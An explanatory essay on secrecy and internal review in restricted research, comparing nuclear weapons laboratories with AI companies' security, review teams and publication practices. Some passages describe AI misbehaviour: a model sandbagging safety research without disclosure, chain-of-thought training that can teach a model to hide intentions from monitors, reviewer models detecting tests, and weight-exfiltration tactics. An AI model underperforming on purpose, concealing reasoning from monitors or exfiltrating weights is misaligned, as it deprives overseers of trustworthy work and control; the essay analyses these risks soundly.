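The strictest protection is an air gap, which keeps a network disconnected from the internet. The best-known example in AI is at Los Alamos. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer there, for scientists from Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. Scientists can now use the model on secret data without sending the data to OpenAI, but OpenAI has had to let the model's weights leave its own buildings and trust Los Alamos with them.

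The air gap also prevents OpenAI from monitoring for failures over the internet, as it does with its public products, so the company presumably depends on cleared staff to report them. Malware can still cross an air gap. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, reached computers with no internet connection, probably on USB drives.

### Why slow connections protect weights but not ideas

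Limits on outgoing data work because model weights are large. Suppose a thief inside a data centre wants to copy one terabyte of weights over a connection limited to 10 megabits per second. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the copying takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days. Security staff have that long to notice the unauthorised transfer.

A two-page description of a training method might take up 5 kilobytes, or 40,000 bits, and would cross the same connection in 0.004 seconds. To make the transfer take a full day, the company would have to limit the connection to less than half a bit per second, or about 17 seconds per letter. Nobody could do research on a system that slow, so rate limits can protect weights but not insights.

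Even the weights could take less than nine days to steal. A thief who stored each number in 4 bits instead of 16 could finish in a little over two days and still have a useful, slightly worse model. Normal traffic can also hide the theft. If a public product sends out 1,000 megabits per second, a thief who diverts 1 per cent of that has the same 10 megabits per second. Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing Model Exfiltration with Upload Limits* (2024) suggests limiting the total amount of data that can leave, so that a thief can't succeed by copying slowly.

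This difference in size affects how companies spend money on security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. They also point out that protecting insights requires good weight security, since weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

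### Two security events in autumn 2026

The two best-known security events of autumn 2026 involved no known theft of model weights. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the allegations in the first. On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier and that its contents were encrypted. Security cameras had filmed an OpenAI engineer near the room on several dates, though he was not authorized to enter it or attend meetings there. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research and the company's technical progress.

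Federal agents arrested the engineer on 9 October. The engineer pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations and will stand trial on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors have not charged the engineer with espionage, and OpenAI says it found no proof that the engineer took source code or customer data. The defence lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). At a November hearing, the judge worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should.

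The protections around the weights did not guard against the recorder, whoever planted it. An hour of speech recorded at 16 kilobits per second fills about 7 megabytes, which would take six seconds to send over the 10-megabit connection. Someone could also carry a recorder out in a pocket without using the connection. OpenAI's staff found the device within days, but nobody has said publicly whether it captured anything important.

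The second event was a break-in by Cathedral, a security startup founded a few months earlier. Cathedral said its AI agents exploited flaws in other companies' software to get into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. According to Tangermann, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it involved only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. Anthropic also said the agents did not reach source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026).

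The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, and that Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. It also says Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's software before turning to another company's product. Each company's account serves its interests, since Cathedral sells security to federal agencies and Anthropic benefits from looking secure. If Anthropic's account is right, its inner defences held, but a few days of attacks by a startup are a weak test compared with what a state could attempt.

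Even on Anthropic's account, the agents reached the kinds of records in which insights often turn up. A Slack message from the sales team may contain nothing of scientific value, but one careless sentence about a training method would be enough to reveal an insight. Outside suppliers are a recurring weakness. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists vendors with access to information among the routes attackers could use to steal from AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that, in an earlier incident, a group of Discord users, one of them linked to a supplier, got access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day of its debut.

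### Proving that a barrier held

An enclave protects its owner's secrets from visiting researchers, but the owner runs the computers and may be able to read everything the visitors type, including their unpublished ideas. This seldom matters with health records, because the agency holding them usually isn't competing with the researchers, but an AI company may well be. Anyone who uses the company's tools for unpublished research relies on it to keep customers' work separate from its own, and outsiders usually have no way to check that it does.

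This became a public dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The dispute is only about credit, because a computer has checked the proof.

Live Science reported both sides of the dispute in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, says OpenAI adopted their method after hearing of their unpublished work. He had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the two months before the announcement. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

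The idea could have travelled in at least three ways, and the evidence would differ for each. If OpenAI had trained the model on the prompts, dated records of the training data should show it. This route is impossible if the model finished training before Buckmaster wrote the prompts. If an employee had read the conversations, access logs should show it, provided they cover every way of opening the conversations. But if someone had merely mentioned that a certain method was working, there might be no record. Such a remark could tell a rival where to direct 10,000 agents, and even a perfect barrier around the prompts wouldn't have stopped it.

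Buckmaster's suspicion is understandable given the timing, but mathematicians who have read the same literature often arrive at the same method independently. OpenAI holds most of the records that could confirm or refute the suspicion, though even OpenAI can't easily prove that nobody there heard a rumour. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations can break down even without the outside force that OpenAI's solution required. The proof is good evidence that they understood the problem well, but it doesn't establish what OpenAI knew in September.

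Companies can test such a barrier before a dispute arises by putting distinctive made-up phrases into test accounts and later checking whether a new model can complete them. A completed phrase would prove a leak, but a failure to complete any would be much weaker evidence that the barrier had worked, because models don't memorise everything they see once and can absorb an idea without its wording.

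An independent examiner of the Navier–Stokes case would need the dates of the training data, the records of who had access to Buckmaster's conversations, and the earliest document showing OpenAI's team had chosen its method. If that document predated Buckmaster's work with Alpöge, it would largely clear OpenAI. A later date would leave the question open, since the team could still have thought of the method on its own.

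## Reviewing results inside the institution

Keeping a result secret within an enclave does not make it more likely to be right, so institutions that do restricted research rely on internal review, in which people inside the institution who did not produce a result examine it critically. Weapons laboratories have done this for eighty years, and AI companies have begun to set up similar arrangements.

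The most thorough form of internal review is for a second team to repeat the work using its own methods. Red teaming takes less work because the team attacks a result or safeguard without rebuilding it. A standing panel of experts considers the questions management brings to it, and a classified journal sends secret papers to referees with security clearances.

| Form of review | Who usually chooses the reviewers | What they see | Who must answer them |
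|---|---|---|---|
| Second team | Management, sometimes at a rival laboratory | The problem and the raw data | The first team, if the two results differ |
| Red team | Management | The finished result or system, often with internal documents | The authors, if management insists |
| Standing panel | Management, or the panel itself | Documents and briefings on the question it has to settle | Often nobody, since the panel only advises |
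| Classified journal | The editors | The paper, but seldom all the data or code | The authors, if they want to publish |

If nobody has to respond to internal reviewers, their criticisms can be correct and still change nothing. Reviewers may also decide not to object at all if their next promotion depends on the author's boss.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

A famous internal check in secret science addressed a question that nobody could safely settle by experiment. Manhattan Project physicists wondered whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and whether that reaction would then heat enough of the surrounding air to spread around the world. In a 1991 interview that undefined314 quotes on Physics Forums, the physicist Hans Bethe recalled that Edward Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, whom Bethe called "a very good calculator".

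Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report, LA-602, dated August 1946, a year after the first bombs. They compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which electrons in the air radiate energy away. Air is so transparent that this radiation escapes. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose assumptions that overstated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that every collision between two nuclei caused a reaction and that each reaction released as much energy as the most dangerous one they could identify. Even then, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature, although only by a factor of roughly two at the most extreme ones. They still admitted a "distant possibility" that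 the air might burn in some more complicated way, and wrote that the lack of good experimental data "makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

Their conclusion was correct, but the review behind it was narrow. Teller, the keenest advocate of a hydrogen bomb, chose the man who did the check and then signed the report himself. Scientists outside the project couldn't examine the argument. In early 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, worried that a planned underwater test might ignite the sea. He admitted he knew little nuclear physics, but said that to an outsider the case for running even a slight risk looked "exceedingly weak". His warning reached General Groves, but it isn't clear that it changed anything. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, published a fuller calculation in an open journal and ruled out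 both dangers.

Exaggerating the danger guards against errors in numbers that reviewers know to be uncertain, but not against wrongly dismissing something as irrelevant. In March 1954, Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb designed at Los Alamos, exploded with a force of 15 megatons. Its designers had expected about 6 because they assumed that one form of lithium in its fuel would contribute almost nothing.

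### Rival laboratories as a second team

The designers of Castle Bravo learned of their mistake from the explosion. The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, so its weapons laboratories can no longer find errors that way. They now depend much more on calculations, tests of individual parts and review.

The United States has two laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, that can each design the nuclear part of a warhead. They compete, but their staff can get clearance for the same secrets, so each laboratory can check the other's work. They use different methods on the same problems, which makes them less likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

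In the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), an expert committee judged review at the three laboratories to be "healthy and robust" overall. It credited review with improving scientists' understanding of how plutonium behaves and ages, but found few other cases in which reviewers had forced a major change of course. The committee also looked for problems that review had missed and found no clear example. This is weaker evidence that review works than it seems, because without test explosions a flaw that the laboratories overlooked could stay hidden for decades.

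Much of the benefit of review came while designers prepared for it. The National Academies committee thought expert designers were more likely than their reviewers to find mistakes in their own work, because most mistakes are subtle and turn up when designers recalculate everything for the review. A team may therefore benefit a good deal from reviewers who find nothing, provided it expects them to ask hard questions.

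The committee also found weaknesses. A panel made up only of insiders may be too close to a technology to notice its subtle flaws. Sandia's written rules called for outside experts, but the committee thought Sandia should use more of them. The National Academies noted that, for most reviews, Los Alamos and Livermore had no written rules on when to hold them, who should take part or what to do about the findings. Without such rules, a manager can leave out an awkward critic or let an objection lapse without breaking any procedure.

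Rivalry doesn't guarantee scrutiny either. In the competition to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, experts from the competing laboratories had no chance to criticise each other's ideas before the designs went to the government. The competition produced inventive designs but left deep resentment. The committee recommended that in future, rival laboratories review each other's work and answer the criticisms before presenting designs to officials.

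AI companies can't easily copy this arrangement. The US government pays for both design laboratories and can require them to share secrets with each other. Nobody has that authority over Anthropic and OpenAI, so a company that wants a second team usually has to build one from its own staff, who know the same methods and use the same software.

### Advisers who choose their own members

JASON, a standing panel founded in 1960, avoids part of this problem by drawing on people who work elsewhere. Its few dozen scientists spend their summers studying technical questions for US agencies. An agency sets the question and provides secret material, but the members don't depend on the agency for their careers.

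JASON also chooses its own members. FAS's *JASON Abides* (2020) argues that this stops officials from skewing the group's studies by appointing political allies or unqualified people. Self-selection could also preserve the group's blind spots from one generation to the next. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made a similar complaint in 2002, after JASON refused to admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer whom the agency had proposed. According to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor After DARPA Cancels Contract*, the members decided that the three fell short of their standards. DARPA cancelled its contract with JASON, and a spokesperson said the group leaned too heavily towards physics.

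Another Pentagon office took over the funding, then ended its contract with JASON in 2019. According to FAS's *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, that office refused to discuss its reasons. JASON won a competition for a new contract in 2020, but the two cancellations show that a panel that picks its own members can still depend on a sponsor that dislikes its answers.

POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats* points out that the Pentagon is free to ignore JASON's advice, although the members' expertise often carries weight. In one case, POGO reports, Congress ended a programme and saved at least tens of millions of dollars, far more than JASON cost that year. It is hard to say how typical this was, because JASON's sponsors classify or restrict most of its reports.

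### Journals for readers with clearances

Unlike the other forms of internal review, a classified journal creates a permanent record that people on unrelated projects can find and criticise later. The US military had one, the *Journal of Defense Research*, from 1969. In a 1985 report included in The Black Vault's collection *Journal of Defense Research*, a Pentagon task force called the journal "mission essential" and recommended keeping it, with some changes.

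The *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering*, or JSCoRE, followed in 2013 for secret work on computer security. Malakoff (2013) reports in *Hey, You've Got to Hide Your Work Away* that its founders believed the lack of a peer-reviewed outlet was holding back the quality of secret research. They promised an editorial board with experts from inside and outside government. Authors submit papers by 11 July each year, and readers get the journal over secret government networks. People can volunteer as reviewers, according to the journal's page on the website of NITRD, a federal research office (*Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering (JSCoRE)*).

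Referees can make authors explain a method or withdraw a claim before publication, which is more power than most advisory panels have. A classified journal can also give researchers some credit for secret work, at least among colleagues with clearance. JSCoRE asks authors for titles and abstracts that can appear in public indexes, so outsiders may learn that a paper exists.

Outsiders have learned little about the contents of one classified cybersecurity journal. FAS's *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity* describes how the National Security Agency released the tables of contents of the journal's first three volumes after a freedom of information request, but blacked out many titles. A public report by government auditors had already cited one of the withheld titles.

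The journalist Wayne Biddle was scathing about the journal's claim to peer review, writing in *JSCoRE* that a secret journal "is a kaffeeklatsch, not a scientific forum". That goes too far, because a cleared referee can find real mistakes, and authors who must satisfy a referee will probably take more care. But Biddle is right that outsiders have only the editors' word for the quality of the refereeing. They can't see how many papers the referees reject, or whether anyone later corrects the ones that appear.

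### The X-ray laser at Livermore

Internal critics may also find a problem but fail to reach the people making the decisions. This happened at Livermore in the 1980s with the X-ray laser, a proposed weapon that would have turned the energy of a nuclear explosion into beams for destroying Soviet missiles. The laser was central to President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, and its main advocates were Teller, who had helped found the laboratory, and his protégé Wood. Roy Woodruff, the associate director responsible for the programme, thought they were overselling it.

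In December 1983 Teller wrote to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he told the arms negotiator Paul Nitze that a single laser the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the Soviet Union's entire land-based missile force. That version of the laser existed mainly in theory, and nobody had tried it in a nuclear test.

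Woodruff drafted a correction to each letter. In the second, he called a weapon like the one Teller described "not impossible, but very unlikely". The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, said he preferred that Woodruff not send them, and Woodruff didn't. *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, gives Batzel's reasons. Batzel thought Keyworth, a physicist, already knew that Teller was an optimist. He also objected that the letter to Nitze discussed funding, which should have gone through the Department of Energy.

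Woodruff did raise some of his objections in person. He met Keyworth eight weeks after Teller's letter to Keyworth, and Nitze six weeks after Teller's letter to Nitze. He spent about two hours with Nitze but left nothing in writing, so Nitze had Teller's claims on paper but had to rely on memory for Woodruff's reply. Woodruff never presented his case to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, who had received a similar letter. He also could not get a meeting with William Casey, the CIA director, whom Wood had briefed in April 1985.

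Some of the figures in that briefing were wrong. A Livermore scientist had warned that the reflectors used to measure the laser's brightness could glow from the heat of the bomb. Los Alamos physicists later confirmed the problem, and Livermore revised its results in the summer of 1985. The laboratories' internal scrutiny had corrected the physics, but only after Casey had heard the original figures.

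Woodruff's account is open to serious challenge. GAO found that most of the claims he disputed resembled the laboratory's official statements, including some of his own. In January 1984 he described two of the three measurements as in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. Livermore scientists disagreed about whether Teller and Wood had been inaccurate, and the officials who heard the two men told an investigator that they had not felt misled.

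However, the auditors used the laboratory's official statements as their standard without checking whether those statements were true. If the whole laboratory was too optimistic, Teller's claims would look normal by comparison. According to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*, a congressman demanded that GAO retract the report as misleading and biased, but the agency stood by it. The Department of Energy had also commissioned two investigations, one by a president of Sandia and the other by a former director of Livermore. Both investigators therefore came from the weapons laboratories whose conduct was in question.

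Woodruff gave up his post in October 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987) describes a grievance letter in which he wrote that staying would have lent his credibility to Teller and Wood, and that Batzel afterwards downgraded him to an entry-level analyst. A university official called the dispute "a valid difference of opinion". The newspaper's *Research Scientist Resigns Administrative Post at Weapons Lab* reports that when the press described flaws in the laser in 1985, the laboratory denied that they were linked to Woodruff's move. It said it couldn't discuss the flaws because much of the research was secret.

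The energy secretary, John Herrington, later told reporters that disputes like the one over the weapon, which was never built, should be "fought out inside the lab". The Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public* also quotes him as saying he would put his money on Teller. But Woodruff had already tried to settle the matter inside the laboratory, where the director could decide which letters were sent out.

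### Review teams at AI companies

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team acts as a red team for the company's own safety arguments. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, though not negligible, risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help cause a catastrophe. The team wrote a separate review of the draft. Anthropic chooses the team's members and decides what to do about their objections, so the team has no more formal independence than Woodruff had.

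According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR, the report's outside reviewer, an unredacted draft of the internal team's review. Managers who know that an outsider will read the internal objections have a reason to answer them.

The internal process still missed at least one mistake. Anthropic had told METR that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of bad intentions. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions instead of abandoning them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The episode shows that staff with full access to the records could hold a mistaken belief until someone asked them to support it. It isn't evidence that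 the Stress-Testing Team was careless, because the first answer came from a questionnaire.

OpenAI has a standing panel called the Safety Advisory Group. Under the rules for severe risks that OpenAI published in April 2025, the company's leaders appoint the group's members from the company's staff. The group reads reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommends what the company should do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. A board committee can examine that decision, and the board can reverse it.

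The group has one advantage over JASON, because the rules require its advice at set points and leaders can't avoid it by not commissioning a study. But its members work for the people they advise, while a JASON physicist who offends the Pentagon still has a university job. OpenAI has not published a record of how often its leaders have overruled the group and what happened afterwards. Such a record would help outsiders judge how much the group's advice counts.

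### Channels for staff who see a problem

Formal reviewers mostly see what managers send them, so companies also need a way for other employees to report problems. AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* compares what seven leading AI developers have disclosed about their reporting channels. It found wide differences in what the channels cover, how they protect staff from retaliation and how independent the people handling the reports are.

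Since January 2026, California's law on advanced AI has required large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel. Each month, the company must update the person who made a report on its investigation, and it must inform its officers and directors at least every quarter. A rule like this would have helped Woodruff, whose director could stop a letter without telling anyone above him. However, the California law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and an engineer on another team may be the first to notice a problem.

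Compartments make it harder to report problems. An employee may know of a flaw in a secret project but be unable to describe it to a compliance officer who isn't cleared for that project, and managers can easily dismiss a vague complaint. Groves was cleared for everything, so he avoided this difficulty by letting people telephone him directly. An AI company could likewise appoint someone with access to every compartment to hear concerns, but that person would be an obvious target for spies.

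A lack of whistleblower reports is hard to interpret. Anthropic told METR in 2025 that its whistleblowing policies applied to the sabotage report, and that it had received no reports of sabotage-related breaches of its safety policy. There may have been no breaches, but staff could also have been afraid to report them or have worked in compartments where they couldn't see them.

### How many reviewers to clear

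Adding a reviewer raises both the chance of finding a flaw and the chance of a leak. Suppose the hypothetical reviewers from earlier, who each had a 30 per cent chance of noticing a flaw, also each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking. If they act independently, the probability that at least one of n reviewers notices the flaw is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, and the probability that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

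| Reviewers | Chance of finding a flaw | Chance of a leak | Chance of finding a flaw if insiders share blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 3% | 46% |
| 10 | 97% | 10% | 68% |
| 20 | More than 99% | 18% | 70% |

The figures in the last column apply if 30 per cent of flaws lie in assumptions that all the insiders share, like the one about lithium in Castle Bravo. No insider will find those flaws, so the chance of finding a flaw can never exceed 70 per cent, but the chance of a leak keeps rising as the company clears more people.

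An eleventh insider would therefore add less than 1 percentage point to the 68 per cent. An outsider who didn't share the assumptions, and had the same 30 per cent chance of finding each flaw, would add almost 10 points while adding the same risk of a leak. The real probabilities are unknown, and an outsider may take weeks to learn what an insider already knows. Even so, a company that can clear only a few more people should probably look for ones who think differently from its staff.

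Reviewers who work separately can also help estimate how many flaws they have missed. Suppose one finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the flaws the first one found, so a reasonable guess is that the second found half of all the flaws, which would make 20 in total. Together they have found 16, leaving about 4. This method also fails when the reviewers share assumptions, because a flaw that neither could have noticed doesn't affect the estimate.

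### AI models as reviewers

An AI model seems to avoid this trade-off, because a company can use it to review secret work without adding a person to the compartment. If the model runs on computers inside the compartment, and the company doesn't later train other models on what it read, the review need not create a new route for leaks. The model can also read far more code and experimental records than a human reviewer has time for.

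Ten copies of a model don't provide ten independent reviews, because they have the same weights and learned from the same data. If one copy misses a flaw, the others will often miss it too. Different instructions can make their answers vary, but they can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Another company's model would have different blind spots, but using it would usually mean sending secrets to a rival or persuading the rival to hand over its weights. A freely downloadable model avoids both difficulties, although it may be weaker than the company's own.

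A company also has to ask whether the model is reviewing as well as it can, especially when the work concerns the safety of that model or its successors. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Human reviewers can also be lazy or dishonest, but a company may use the same model for thousands of reviews, so one hidden tendency could affect all of them.

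People must still decide what to do with the concerns the model flags. If it lists 200 concerns about a project and only 10 are real, a busy team may stop reading before reaching those 10. Requiring a named employee to accept or reject each serious concern in writing would at least leave a record for later reviewers.

A company can test an AI reviewer by planting errors in old experiments and counting how many the reviewer finds. If it finds 40 out of 50, that is good evidence it can catch errors of those kinds, provided it doesn't detect the test and perform better than usual as a result. But staff can plant only errors they have thought of, so the test won't cover mistaken assumptions that they all share.

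## Deciding what may be published

After internal reviewers accept a result, the institution must decide whether to release it and in what form. This decision, called publication review, controls what other scientists can check. A company can use it to withhold instructions for causing harm, but also a paper that makes its product look bad.

### From draft to decision

Usually, a researcher submits a finished draft for review days or weeks before a conference deadline. A manager or committee reads it, sometimes with lawyers, security staff and the press office. The reviewers can approve the draft, ask for changes, delay it, limit it to selected readers or refuse it.

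Much depends on what happens if the reviewers do nothing. At MIRI, results stayed secret by default. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) attached a more generous rule to a cryptography grant in 1980. According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), the researcher had to withhold any result that might need to be secret while officials examined it, but the officials had only sixty days to finish.

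The big AI conferences each take papers once a year, so a researcher who misses a deadline by a week because of a delay may wait months for the next suitable one. Another group may publish the same idea in the meantime.

The number of approvers also affects how many papers are published. Suppose each of five people would block one paper in ten, for unrelated reasons. If all five must agree, only about 59 per cent of papers (0.9⁵) will get through. Approvers also have a reason to be cautious. A manager may have to answer for approving a paper that causes trouble, but hardly anyone notices when a useful paper never appears.

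In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues recommend a more formal system for AI companies. Authors would fill in a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publication, and a review board drawn from the safety and security teams would consider the risks. The company would store unpublished findings in a private repository and record the date of each, which would help researchers show later that they had a result first.

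One reason for caution is that a company can publish a withheld result later but can't take back a published one. However, withholding can also do permanent damage. If a rival releases an unsafe model that an unpublished technique would have fixed, publishing the technique afterwards won't undo harm the model has already done.

An author who loses the argument may have nobody to appeal to, and can then only drop the paper, accept the changes or leave the company.

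### Danger, commercial value and reputation

Companies hold back papers mainly to prevent misuse, protect trade secrets and avoid bad publicity, and a single paper can raise all three concerns. Suppose a company's researchers find prompts that defeat the safety training of its own model and two rivals' models. Their draft lists the prompts, traces the weakness to a detail of how the company trains its model, and includes a chart showing that its model did worst of the three. A security reviewer will worry about the prompts, a product manager about the training detail, and the press office about the chart.

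| Reason for review | Question | Reasonable response | When the reason lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Could someone use this to cause harm? | Warn the other developers and leave out the working prompts | When the developers have fixed the weakness |
| Commercial value | Would this save a rival time or money? | Cut or delay the training detail | When rivals know the method or no longer need it |
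| Reputation | Would this embarrass the company? | Correct anything false or unfair, and publish the rest | Perhaps never |

If separate people handled these questions, the draft could appear quickly without the prompts, and the training detail could follow a few months later. A single committee is more likely to give a single answer, such as "too sensitive", and the author can't tell whether the problem is the prompts or the chart. The committee's members may not know either, since people who dislike a paper for one reason are easily persuaded by others. Danger is the most respectable of the three reasons, so a reviewer worried about embarrassment has a motive to cite the risk from attackers instead.

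Commercial pressure can favour publication as well as secrecy. Wasil and colleagues point out that publishing can attract investors and talented researchers. This gives companies a reason to publish impressive results, but much less reason to publish papers about their products' faults.

### Google's sensitive topics and the Gebru paper

Google is the best-known example of this confusion. In December 2020 Reuters reported that the company had added a "sensitive topics" review to its ordinary checks for problems such as disclosing trade secrets. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or politics. In one case, a senior manager told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in a paper about recommendation systems. They later removed all references to Google's products.

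Asking for a positive tone has nothing to do with danger. Unlike an outright refusal, it leaves readers with a published paper and no way of knowing that someone softened it.

The dispute over a paper by Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, became public in the same month. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which she wrote with colleagues and two linguists from the University of Washington, argued that ever larger language models used a lot of energy and absorbed prejudices from datasets too big for anyone to examine. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked who had objected and set conditions for staying, saying she would discuss a departure date if Google did not meet them. Google said it was accepting her resignation immediately, but Gebru says it fired her.

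Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, gave two reasons for the decision. He said the authors had submitted the paper a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. A group of Google employees replied that the company often approved papers at equally short notice.

Dean's second objection was scientific and may have been fair. But the conference's referees could judge the paper's coverage of earlier research themselves, and they accepted the paper. Language models were also becoming central to Google's business, so the company had an interest in how the paper described them. Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive topics review. Without the reviewers' names or original comments, outsiders can't tell whether Google would have raised the same objection to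 a paper that praised its models but had similar gaps in its references.

In early 2021, Google's managers told staff that they were trying out a questionnaire to assess each project's risks, and that most papers would need no extra vetting.

### Embargoes at DeepMind and disagreement at OpenAI

Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, later made publication harder for openly competitive reasons. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report, which said DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several staff members before publishing. Former researchers said the company was especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals such as GPT-4.

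If the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance still halves every eight months, as it did until 2023, then by the end of a six-month embargo the best methods will need about 40 per cent less computing power than when the authors finished the paper. The delay protects a real commercial lead, but it can also make a safety finding much less useful, since the company may have replaced the model it concerns. Still, a fixed embargo is better for science than an open-ended refusal, because everyone knows when it will end.

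The Financial Times also reported a claim that DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocked papers on security weaknesses and said it gave affected companies time to fix flaws before publishing. Outsiders cannot tell whether an unpublished paper is waiting for a rival to fix a flaw or managers have shelved it to avoid a quarrel.

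At OpenAI, people who have worked there disagree about how much the company holds back. The essay collects several accounts:

- Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that more people worked on safety than outsiders might guess, but that most of their work went unpublished.
- Leo Gao, a researcher there, said OpenAI published most of its research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Gao added that colleagues who felt less able to ignore objections might have a different experience.
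- Steven Adler, who has left the company, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks.
- A former policy researcher said that approval had become harder to get over the past few years, particularly for a paper that described a problem without offering a solution.
- A former member of the technical staff said the Superalignment team, which OpenAI has since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish.

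These accounts conflict less than they seem to. French-Owen was describing a large body of work, mainly on practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm, while Gao was describing the much smaller field of existential risk research. OpenAI could publish most of that research and still leave most of its safety work unpublished. The others' accounts may differ because they worked on different teams, some in earlier years. But nobody gave a count of papers submitted and refused, and people who met resistance may be more willing to talk about it than people who didn't.

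The complaint that a paper raises problems without offering solutions resembles Google's complaint in 2020, when Dean faulted Gebru's paper for neglecting efforts to fix the harms it described. Requiring solutions before publication would be a bad rule, because outsiders are often best placed to find them.

### The safety hoarding argument

*On closed-door AI safety research* defines "safety hoarding" as withholding important safety research for commercial advantage. Its author is confident that leading AI companies keep some safety research to themselves, but is much less sure why they do.

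A company could gain from withholding safety research. Safety and reliability help sell AI to businesses, so a technique that stops a model from cheating on its tasks may be worth keeping from rivals. If governments tighten the rules, a company that can already comply will have a head start. A company may also stay quiet about an effective safeguard that it considers too expensive to use, because people might ask why the product doesn't include it. A paper about an unsolved danger may also be bad publicity.

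If companies hoard their findings, several will pay to discover the same thing, and some will release models that a rival knew how to make safer. Outside researchers will also have to guess which problems the companies have already solved.

The essay's best evidence of such behaviour comes from another industry. In interviews published in April 2025, people at self-driving car companies said their firms treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. One called data "the new gold". This makes it plausible that AI companies hoard safety knowledge too, but the incentives differ, because people who buy self-driving cars care a great deal about whether their own car will crash.

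A reader of the essay raised much the same point as an objection. If a model endangers everyone, its customers bear only a tiny share of the risk, so they have little reason to pay more for a vendor that reduces it. On this view, companies would hoard techniques that prevent everyday failures, such as a model deleting a customer's files, but would gain little by hoarding research on catastrophes. The author replied that everyday failures and catastrophic risks are hard to separate. A model that secretly uses its owner's computers for its own purposes is both a business problem and a warning of something worse.

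The author thinks most unpublished safety work probably has an innocent explanation. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and researchers under pressure may prefer to apply a technique to the next model. Much of the work is careful engineering that its authors don't consider new enough to publish. Some findings are dangerous to release, such as a jailbreak that still works, and others are so preliminary that they might cause a false alarm. Another worry is that models learn to misbehave from papers about misbehaving AI.

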